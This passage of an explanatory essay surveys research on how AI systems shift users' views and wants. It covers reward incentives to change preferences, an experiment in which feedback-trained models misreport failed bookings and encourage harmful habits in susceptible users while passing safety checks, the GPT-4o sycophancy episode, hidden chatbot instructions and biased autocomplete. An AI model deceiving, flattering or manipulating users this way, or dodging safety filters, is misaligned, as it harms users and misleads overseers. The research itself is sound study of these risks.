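All three tests in the combination are hard to apply to people who get nearly all their information from one source. They can't tell whether the source's disclosures are complete, may not know what it leaves out, and have little other information to help them decide whether to trust it.

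## Why would an AI system steer people without being told to?

A conversational AI system, a language model that answers questions and gives advice, can steer people even when nobody plans it. Developers train these systems by rewarding results, and changing what the user wants is sometimes the easiest way to get the result. A system can also absorb a slant from its training data, or get one from a business that builds a product on it. If the system became somebody's one source for nearly everything, its owner could also use it deliberately to push a view, as the editor of a town's only newspaper can.

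### When changing the user pays

Suppose an app shows its user either news or drama each round, and its developers train it to maximise her total satisfaction over ten rounds. At first she values news at 6 and drama at 4. Three rounds of drama change her tastes, so that she values news at 2 and drama at 10.

If the app serves only news, it earns 10 × 6 = 60. If it serves only drama, it earns 3 × 4 + 7 × 10 = 82. Training will therefore favour drama, which changes her tastes, although she preferred news and nobody told the app to change them.

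The result depends on how many rounds the training takes into account. News earns more than drama over four rounds, 24 to 22, but drama earns more over five, 32 to 30.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a general model of such cases. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence. A system observes the state of the world and acts, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

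- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the "cognitive states" the person could be in, which cover tastes, beliefs and emotions
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

In the app's case, S counts the servings of drama so far, Θ contains the user's old and new tastes, and T switches her from the old to the new after the third serving. Because T updates θ as well as s, the app's actions can change the function that scores them.

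Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. The app's problem fits this definition because the user's old tastes favour news in every round, while her new ones always favour drama.

They say a policy influences someone if it makes their cognitive state likely to develop differently than it would if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy influences the person. They then prove a theorem for simple cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than any available without it, an objective that adds up satisfaction moment by moment will reward influence once the training horizon is long enough. For the app, the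 averages are 10 and 6, and a horizon of five rounds is enough.

Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably stop it from steering people. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose a clickbait headline, even if the headline loses readers' trust later. Optimizing over the next year may lead it to avoid that headline.

### Whose wants count?

The same two courses of action get very different scores depending on which tastes we use to judge them.

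| Tastes used for scoring | Ten rounds of news | Ten rounds of drama |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes in each round | 60 | 82 |
| Her original tastes throughout | 60 | 40 |
| Her tastes at the end of that course | 60 | 100 |
| Her drama-loving tastes throughout | 20 | 100 |

More data about the user wouldn't settle which row to use, since the table already assumes we know everything about her tastes. Choosing the objective means choosing whose wants count. The numbers also don't show whether the change was good for her. If we relabel "drama" as "opera" and imagine a patient teacher, the arithmetic stays the same, but most people will feel differently about the result. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, some of which look like manipulation under one story and welcome help under another. Whether her new taste is her own depends on how she came to have it, which the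 scores don't measure.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a flaw in each. The first roughly matches the objective of recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time. The third is close to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. They think the third gives even more scope for influence, because it ignores what people wanted beforehand.

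Scoring by original wants can still push people away from those wants, even though it favours news in the app's case. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate being one. A system that scores by his original ambition will encourage him to write and keep him writing, however miserable he gets.

Other objectives avoid influence by permitting the system to do very little. One that Carroll and colleagues propose requires the system to score at least as well as doing nothing, judged from every cognitive state the person could reach. What this allows the app to serve depends on what "doing nothing" means. If the user would otherwise have had no entertainment, news and drama both pass, because both score positively under both sets of tastes. If she would have read the news by herself, inaction already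 scores 60 under her original tastes. Serving even one drama would bring the score below 60, so the app may only serve what she would have read anyway.

These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often real systems face such choices, or whether training would find the influential policy when one exists.

### Training on approval

Developers can't observe users' satisfaction directly, so they rely on signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model trains on such ratings. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. The conversations covered therapy, bookings, politics and advice about risky choices.

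Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when told about an error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

The therapy conversations produced the most worrying result. Some simulated users were described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2 percent of users were like this, the model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else suitable advice. Someone who checked 100 random conversations would expect to find about two bad ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

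Safety measures helped only in some cases. In the therapy conversations, mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, though the model's scores on safety tests improved. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false reports about bookings. But the trained model began to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. A check for false statements would have missed this, because the model was now steering what the user wanted instead of misreporting the facts.

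The study used only simulated users, who may reward things that real users wouldn't. It is good evidence that training on ratings can produce a model that finds and exploits a susceptible minority if one exists. It doesn't show that any company's product has done so.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a 25 April update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model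 slightly "off", but that OpenAI released it because users liked it in trials that compared versions. The diagnosis is OpenAI's own, but it fits the simulations well.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That could reduce flattery that people tire of, just as a longer view reduces clickbait. It could also create the app's problem, since drama wins only if the developers count at least five rounds. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce notably more harm than training over one or two. They expected manipulation to become more effective as training methods improved.

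### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training on human preferences makes it worse. In the standard method, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it without changing too much. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. β sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers.

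In an invented example, a model agrees with a user's false belief 30 percent of the time before training, and a reward model scores agreement 1 point higher than correction. With β = 1, the weight on agreement is 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815, against 0.7 for correction, so the trained model agrees 54 percent of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 76 percent of the time. But if the original model agreed only 1 percent of the time, training with β = 1 raises this to less than 3 percent. A small preference for agreement in the reward model therefore matters most where the original model's response was uncertain.

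Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models have such a preference. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. So preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what the raters rewarded.

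They suspect the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a false belief then also judges whether it should be corrected. Thumbs-up ratings work this way. This is plausible but still a conjecture.

Approval can't be the whole explanation. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. They compared each model's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model shifted its answers toward such claims to some extent, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. Models seem to learn this deference from ordinary text.

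The pattern was different when the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model. Some of those versions had only learned to imitate example answers and hadn't yet trained on anyone's preferences, so a company that stopped using thumbs-up ratings might still have a chatbot that backs down too easily. The models were fairly small and answered only multiple-choice questions, so larger chatbots may behave differently in open conversation.

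### Inherited and paid-for slants

Models learn more than deference from people. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that the people who rate answers for training are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated. Averaging their ratings also suppresses minority preferences among them. If 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like careful qualifications, everyone gets direct answers. Gârbacea cites earlier findings that models' opinions are closer to those of liberal, educated Western groups than to those of other people, and that models asked what a wedding looks like tend to describe a Western one.

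A slant of this kind, like the housing charity's ten-day rule for motions, may have no manipulator behind it. A developer who discovers the slant and keeps it because the answers get good ratings is harder to clear of manipulation, particularly on Klenk's indifference view.

Gârbacea proposes fitting models to individual users, within limits, which would help people who are poorly served by models fitted to the average user. But a system with detailed information about each user could also identify the susceptible 2 percent, and Gârbacea lists psychological manipulation and locking people into their present values among the risks.

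Other slants are deliberate but hidden from the user. A business that runs a chatbot usually gives it standing instructions that users don't see. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to its instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. People noticed because the answers were obviously off the subject. An instruction to mention one party's best argument first whenever a political topic came up would have been much harder to notice.

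Advertising gives companies a lasting motive to give their systems subtler instructions. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and said it would label them and keep them from influencing the answers. A labelled advertisement beside an answer passes the publicity test. If payment changed the order of the products within the answer, the chatbot would be doing what the financial adviser did when she listed her sponsor's account first. Even if advertisements stay out of the answers, a company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to train its system to keep them there. Carroll and colleagues expect such commercial pressures to conflict often with users' well-being.

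### Removing the incentive

One remedy is to change what training rewards, so that the system gets no reward for altering the user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts by separating out the "delicate" parts of the world, such as someone's political beliefs, which designers can't easily write a reward for and which deliberate interference can easily damage. It then diagrams how an action leads to reward. The app's choice of drama affects its reward directly, because the user likes or dislikes the programme, and indirectly, because the programme changes her tastes. A path-specific objective counts the direct effect and ignores any effect that comes through changing her tastes.

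To do this, the designers pick a default action and estimate how the delicate part, here the user's tastes, would develop under it. They then score every possible action as if the tastes had developed that way. Suppose the tastes would stay at 6 for news and 4 for drama under the default. Ten rounds of news then score 60 and ten of drama score 40, so the app serves news.

The app can still respond to changes it didn't cause. If her friends get her interested in drama, the calculation starts from her new tastes and favours drama. This is useful, but it also means a system with no incentive to manipulate anyone could benefit from somebody else's manipulation.

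The method reduces the agent's reward even when it works perfectly. In one example, a person blocks the short path to a melting ice cream. An agent that only maximises reward pushes the person into the river and earns 10, while one with a path-specific objective takes the long way round and earns 1. Nobody would mind that loss, but a company might well mind a drop from 82 to 60.

The default is also hard to estimate. For effects that take more than one step, experiments alone can't identify what the method needs to know, so designers have to add assumptions or use a simulation. They may end up assuming that tastes would stay as they are.

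Removing the incentive doesn't stop people's tastes from changing. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users, by assumption, grew more interested in whatever they saw. Users' tastes drifted more slowly than with the incentive in place, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The app could also still change her tastes if a drama studio paid it 3 points per serving. Drama would then be worth 4 + 3 = 7 against 6 for news, even when calculated with her tastes held fixed. The app would serve drama because of the payment, and after three servings her tastes would change anyway.

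### Penalising the change

Another approach is to estimate how a system would change people and penalize it for those changes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, and used it to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then scored the recommender's choices against three sets of preferences: those users held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

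In a simulation, a recommender trained only on engagement over time scored 7.49 by users' current preferences and −0.08 by their initial ones. A recommender trained on all three scores used in the simulation got 5.28 and 6.21. Judging by their initial preferences, users would clearly prefer the second recommender, but its engagement was about 30 percent lower. The simulation was deliberately designed to reward changing users' preferences, and real users may be harder to change and predict.

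How well a penalty works depends on its size. Suppose the app's user would have kept her original tastes under random recommendations, and each of the two extra scores has weight w. Drama then gets 82 + 80w and news gets 60 + 120w. News scores higher only if w is more than 0.55, and the designers can't tell from the data whether to choose 0.4 or 1.

Shapira and colleagues derive a narrower penalty, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example where agreement rose from 30 to 54 percent, subtracting 1 point from the score of every reply that agrees with the false belief would bring agreement back to 30 percent. They haven't tested this correction in a full training run. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and they admit that an answer can endorse a view through selective framing, which is hard to tell from neutrality.

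### The cost to welcome change

All these remedies rely partly on what people wanted earlier, or would have wanted without the system. This protects people from influence they would regret, but it also preserves their prejudices and bad habits. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that judges its replies by the preferences a man had when he signed up. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them even if he would later have questioned them. Measuring his preferences again every month wouldn't necessarily help, because the chatbot may have reinforced the old ones by then.

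The penalty on induced shifts has a similar fault. It penalizes any departure from the shifts its designers have listed as safe, including harmless and welcome ones. If a good teacher led a twelve-year-old to love the cello, that change would be penalized, because random lessons would probably not have had the same effect.

It might help to let people say which changes they want. Someone who asks a chatbot to teach her Spanish or help her quit smoking has agreed to change in a particular direction, and her original self wouldn't object if it worked. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't express such wishes directly, because it scores what happens to people but not the change from one set of preferences to another. Stated wishes can also conflict. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then months later tells it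 to forget that and order fast food. If she simply changed her mind, it should probably order the food. If the assistant has spent those months soothing her worries about her health because that kept her satisfied, her new request is much weaker evidence of what it should do.

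## Do AI systems shift views and attention without arguing?

An AI system may have no effect on anybody, even if its developers rewarded it for changing people or it absorbed a slant from its training data. Researchers have looked for effects from text that doesn't argue, such as autocomplete suggestions, a summary on a search page or a short account of an old strike. In several experiments, people's stated views moved slightly towards the text's slant, and few of those using autocomplete noticed. There is less evidence on attention, meaning which topics people think and write about, and some of it is reassuring.

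### Autocomplete with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short online post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the suggestions praise social media for half of these writers and criticise it for the other half. The researchers had to repeat the instruction just before each writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the suggestions began to support the opposite view when a writer argued strongly for it.

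Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the side it favored. Convenience explains some of this, since people who finished in under 160 seconds leaned furthest towards the assistant's side. But those who spent four to six minutes also leaned that way, about half as much. On average, writers wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

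The researchers then asked everyone for their own opinion. Among unaided writers, 35 percent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those whose assistant had praised it. Psychologists often report such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Both effects were small, with d = 0.22 for the assistant that praised social media and 0.19 for the one that criticised it. If answers follow a bell curve and d is 0.2, a random person who used the assistant will be closer to its view than a random unaided writer about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the assistant had no effect.

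Only 10 percent of the writers who agreed with the assistant's slant, and only 30 percent of those who disagreed with it, noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the task because they worried that people would then stick to their stated views. The experiment can therefore show that the groups ended up with different views, but not which individuals changed their minds. It also used a deliberately one-sided assistant and a subject on which few people have entrenched views.

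Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including Jakesch, went further in a March 2026 *Science Advances* paper. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, some used an autocomplete that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the autocomplete's arguments before writing without it. On a five-point scale, people who used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than unaided writers. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

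The autocomplete changed people's minds more than the list did. If people had changed their minds only because they learned something new about tests, the two should have worked about equally well. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from writing alongside the suggestions, although people may also have paid more attention to text at the cursor than to a list.

Views also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of autocomplete users who accepted none of the suggested words. Because these users chose to accept nothing, they may have differed from the others from the start. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with the assistant. If that was also true in this experiment, the users who accepted nothing probably started further from the assistant's view, which makes their shift harder to attribute to initial differences.

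For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who used the biased autocomplete moved towards the position its suggestions supported, while the control group's views didn't change. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 experiment provided, because the second experiment tracked individuals and covered some subjects on which many people already have firm opinions.

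The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started writing and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of those who received its suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

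These results raise problems for two ideas that philosophers use to separate legitimate influence from manipulation. The publicity test requires that an influence still work when people know about it. The biased autocomplete did, but apparently because people couldn't correct for the bias or didn't think they needed to, which is no reason to approve of it. People who learned about the bias afterwards also kept their new views, but this isn't reflective endorsement if they thought the bias affected only other people, because they hadn't yet considered how their own views arose.

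It isn't clear why writing with the assistant changes people's answers, but Williams-Ceci mentions several possibilities. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it, or the assistant's points may come to mind more easily. Suppose the housing charity asked its staff for written comments on pay, and gave them an assistant that kept suggesting phrases about vocation. Staff who deleted every such phrase and wrote what they had always meant to write should be unaffected if people infer their opinions from what they write, but they might still be influenced if the effect comes from what is easiest to remember.

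### Accurate accounts with a slant

People ask chatbots for facts more often than they write political posts with a rigged assistant. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this more common use in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. In the study, 1,912 people in the United States read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

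Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher, or had prompted to frame the events in a liberal or conservative way. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

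| Summary | Average opinion | Effect compared with Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The ordinary GPT-4o summaries moved readers about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. When the researchers analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, they found no significant effect of the ordinary summaries in any group, and a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect. An average effect must come from at least some readers, so either the effect is real but too small to detect in the smaller groups, or the overall result is partly due to chance.

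The deliberate framings gave clearer results. Liberal summaries moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while conservative summaries had a significant effect only on readers who were already conservative.

A comparison with Wikipedia also can't show which account is slanted, since Wikipedia's could lean the other way. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots. This makes it more likely that the slant is in the model, but these events are not a representative sample of history, and other models may behave differently.

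Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, calls the effects "modest" in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), but thinks they could compound if someone often goes to chatbots for facts. He also contrasts Wikipedia's transparent editing process with the opaque way companies develop chatbots. A reader who dislikes Wikipedia's account of the strike can contest it by finding out who wrote it and proposing a change, whereas a chatbot's user can only ask for another answer.

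Search engines also show AI summaries to people who never asked a chatbot anything. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, gave 2,004 people mock pages of search results on four disputed health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one that stressed either benefits or harms, at the top or in the middle of the page. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people compared with no summary, in points on the researchers' scales.

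| What the researchers measured | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.375 | −0.398 |
| Intention to act | +0.146 (not significant) | −0.347 |
| Support for related policies | +0.063 (not significant) | −0.340 |

Attitudes moved by about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. Only the summaries about harms significantly affected what people intended to do or which policies they supported. The difference between the two kinds of summary wasn't itself significant, so the results don't show that warnings work better than praise.

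Placement is closer to agenda control, because moving a summary up the page doesn't change its content. Summaries at the top shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, but placement accounted for only about 0.4 percent of the variation in attitudes and had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. If the financial adviser's clients behaved like these participants, she would gain only a little by listing her sponsor's account first.

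Summaries about benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the issue and on people who trusted AI. But the control pages had no summary, so a journalist's summary in the same place might have worked just as well.

### How strong other people's opinions seem

Writing assistants can also affect readers, who judge what other people think partly by what they write. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political propositions from a list of 100. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Unlike the Cornell researchers,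 Röttger and colleagues didn't try to make the assistants favour one side.

Participants edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and in 63 percent of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing how they were written. On scales from 0 to 100, AI help made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. It also made them seem friendlier, less angry and better educated.

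People who had sounded unsure in their own words gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who had sounded sure gained fewer than 3. As a result, writers became harder to tell apart. The distortions persisted but were smaller when the model started from a participant's full paragraph.

The writers may not have changed their minds. A clear paragraph may also make a strong opinion easier to recognise, so some of the apparent extremity could be accurate. But most writers said they didn't want AI to make their political views look more extreme, and many of them then approved paragraphs that did.

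Warnings failed in this case too. In a follow-up with 669 writers, pop-up notices about the distortions had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it to their own. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce how extreme that stance appeared. Training a separate model to choose among several drafts worked better, but people were then less willing to accept the text. A company that trains its assistant on users' approval would therefore have a reason to leave the distortion in.

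In a further test, 8,798 readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found AI writing more persuasive, when the AI had distorted more. This might help the charity's staff. If they all used an assistant to write to the trustees about pay, their letters could sound firmer and more alike than their opinions were, and the trustees might mistake mild discontent for a united demand.

### Would a changed answer become a changed want?

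These experiments measured opinions soon after people used the tool. Dolan notes that it is unclear whether the effect in the autocomplete study lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use. Karell reasonably suggests that small effects may compound, but they may also fade. Between sessions, people talk to friends, read the news and use other products, and the tenth biased suggestion may add little to the first nine.

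Rating something on a five-point scale is also very different from wanting it. Dean stopped looking for other jobs after nine years of discouragement, but nobody in these experiments had to give anything up. Xu and colleagues came closest to measuring wants when they asked what people intended to do, and the answers were mixed.

To find out whether an assistant can shape what people want, researchers could randomly assign people different assistants to use for several months. They would then take the assistants away and offer everyone a choice that required spending real time or money. A lasting difference between the groups would show that the assistants had changed what people chose. The researchers would still have to rule out ordinary learning, since a good assistant might have given only one group true and useful information.

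### Who thinks of a topic first?

An assistant that doesn't change people's opinions may still change what they write about. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session to help them remember their thinking. According to standard theories, people begin writing by searching their memory for something to say. But a suggestion often appeared before these writers had finished searching, and they started checking whether they agreed with it instead.

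One participant said that misinformation and hate speech wouldn't have come to mind without the suggestions. Another had meant to write mostly about the good side of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Rejecting a suggestion didn't always end its influence, because some people then spent their next sentences arguing against it.

The writers felt in control, since they could delete or rewrite anything. But they could only judge the ideas that the assistant showed them.

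Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and sorted the text into 20 topics. The odds that writers wrote about a topic were about four times as high when they had seen at least one suggestion on it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only words people had typed themselves.

These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever people had already begun. Someone already writing about bullying was likely to get a suggestion about bullying. Comparing the groups avoids this problem, since the original researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the favourable one wrote more about friends, family and global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics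 than people who wrote alone.

Writers took about 31 percent of their text from the assistant, on average, but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, which is another sign that they spent time judging its suggestions.

Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting by the news media. The comparison seems fair for the post itself. But the researchers who tested television news in New Haven then asked people which national problems mattered most, and writing about addiction for four minutes may not make someone think it is a more important problem.

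### Chatbots and the public agenda

Stefan Geiß, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared the issues, candidates and parties that chatbots emphasised during Norway's 2025 election campaign with those in search engines and on news websites. When he asked conventional questions, the issues and candidates were very similar in all three. The main difference was that chatbots covered all the major parties roughly equally, while the news media concentrated on the large ones.

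This result is reassuring about whether chatbots are quietly replacing the public agenda with their own. A small survey of voters also suggested that chatbots had little impact at the time, because few people used them and most of those who did asked conventional questions. But the reassurance depends on people continuing to ask such questions. When Geiß added personal details, such as an occupation or ideology, the chatbots emphasised different issues and parties.

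*Hey Google, What is in the News?* (2025), a study by researchers in the Netherlands, surveyed 352 people over seven days to find out how voice assistants, such as Google Assistant, affect which issues people consider most important. The results didn't support the researchers' hypotheses, but people who got news from assistants were less likely to agree on the country's most important issues than people who used social media and news websites.

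Assistants may leave their users with less in common, but people who ask a smart speaker for the news may already have had unusual interests. The researchers also hadn't predicted this pattern, so it needs confirming in another study. Attention to the news and trust in its source also predicted whether people agreed, so the device may be only part of the explanation.

Comparing chatbots with the press can also reveal some omissions. If Norwegian newspapers had heavily covered a tax that chatbots never mentioned, a comparison like Geiß's should have revealed it. It couldn't detect an issue that chatbots, search engines and newspapers all ignored. Outright refusals are easier to notice, and the user can then look elsewhere. But someone who asks for the main ways to cut a heating bill, and gets four of the five, has no reason to suspect that one is missing.

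To check an answer for omissions, researchers therefore need an independent list of what it might have included. Nobody can list everything an answer leaves out, as Polsby might have objected. But researchers could borrow Bachrach and Baratz's solution and look for people with grievances. For example, they could ask tenants or night workers what a fair answer about their situation should mention.

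### Answers that follow the user

The Norwegian results with personal details suggest a separate worry, that chatbots may tell people different things depending on their politics. *AI Pandering* (2026), which hasn't been peer reviewed, used language models to play users with various political outlooks. These simulated users talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology outright.

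Even so, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The pattern was strongest with users who had extreme views and appeared early in the conversations.

This audit measured what chatbots wrote. Its main conversations involved no human users, so they could not show whether people's views change. If chatbots treat real people this way, we would expect them mostly to strengthen opinions that people already hold. That could be harder to detect than a slant in one direction, because an auditor who asked the same question a hundred times without revealing anything about herself might get balanced answers every time and conclude that nothing was wrong.

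When an AI system gives an agreeable answer to a user who hints at his politics, it is also harder to say who is steering whom. The user has, in a sense, chosen the answer, but he doesn't know that someone else asking about the same facts heard more doubt. If he knew, he could at least ask which version the evidence supports.

### How does this compare with open argument?

Chatbots can also argue for a position. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments, with 19,145 participants in total, that used models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the first, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Others watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person making the same case, or watched something unrelated.

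The chatbots raised support for the policy by about 20 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. Chatbots also raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by about 14 points. Based on an earlier experiment, the researchers estimated that a human video would have raised opposition by about 6 points.

In a large 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were about 2.3 percentage points more persuasive when told to rely on information than when simply told to persuade. Lin and colleagues also found that information helped, in a large study published in *Nature* the same year. Chen and colleagues found that the same kind of instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's models substantially less persuasive.

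In the 2023 autocomplete experiment, the share of people who called social media good for society was 10 percentage points higher with the favourable assistant than without one. This effect falls between those of the two campaign videos and is roughly half to three-quarters as large as the chatbots'. The comparison is very rough because the issues and models differ, and opinions about social media may be easier to influence than opinions about immigration. But it suggests that an assistant that never sets out its case can have an effect similar in size to that of a political advertisement.

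Chen and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the conversations, so their larger effects may not last either. Unlike the autocomplete users, their participants could see which side the AI was on, because it argued openly for a policy, and they could object. Any objections were short, though. The median participant in the first experiment typed 68 words, while the median chatbot produced 614.

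## What changes when one system talks with hundreds of millions of people?

Experiments on AI assistants compare people who used one with people who didn't, so they can't show what happens when much of a country uses the same assistant. A slant too small to matter to any single user could then decide a close vote, and people outside the company that makes the assistant might never notice it.

### How many people use chatbots?

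OpenAI said that ChatGPT passed 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and had 1.2 billion by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The company also claims that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five on Google, but it hasn't explained how it made the comparison. Google's Gemini app has also passed 1 billion users, 350 million more than a year earlier, but Google counts monthly users, including people who open the app only once a month (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

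Far fewer people get news from chatbots. An international survey in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 percent of people use them for news each week, up from 7 percent a year before. Only 1 percent call AI their main source of news. Use is highest in the youngest age group, at 17 percent, and lowest in the oldest, at 5 percent.

These figures probably understate how many people could encounter a political slant, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rent increase or a vaccine may not think of the answer as news.

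### Shifts that cancel and shifts that add up

Suppose 100 million people each consult one of 10,000 human advisers, and every adviser has 10,000 clients. Each adviser moves clients by one point on a 100-point scale of support for rent control. If the direction is random and independent for each adviser, about half of them push support up and half push it down, so the effects nearly cancel. The average shift across the population is typically about

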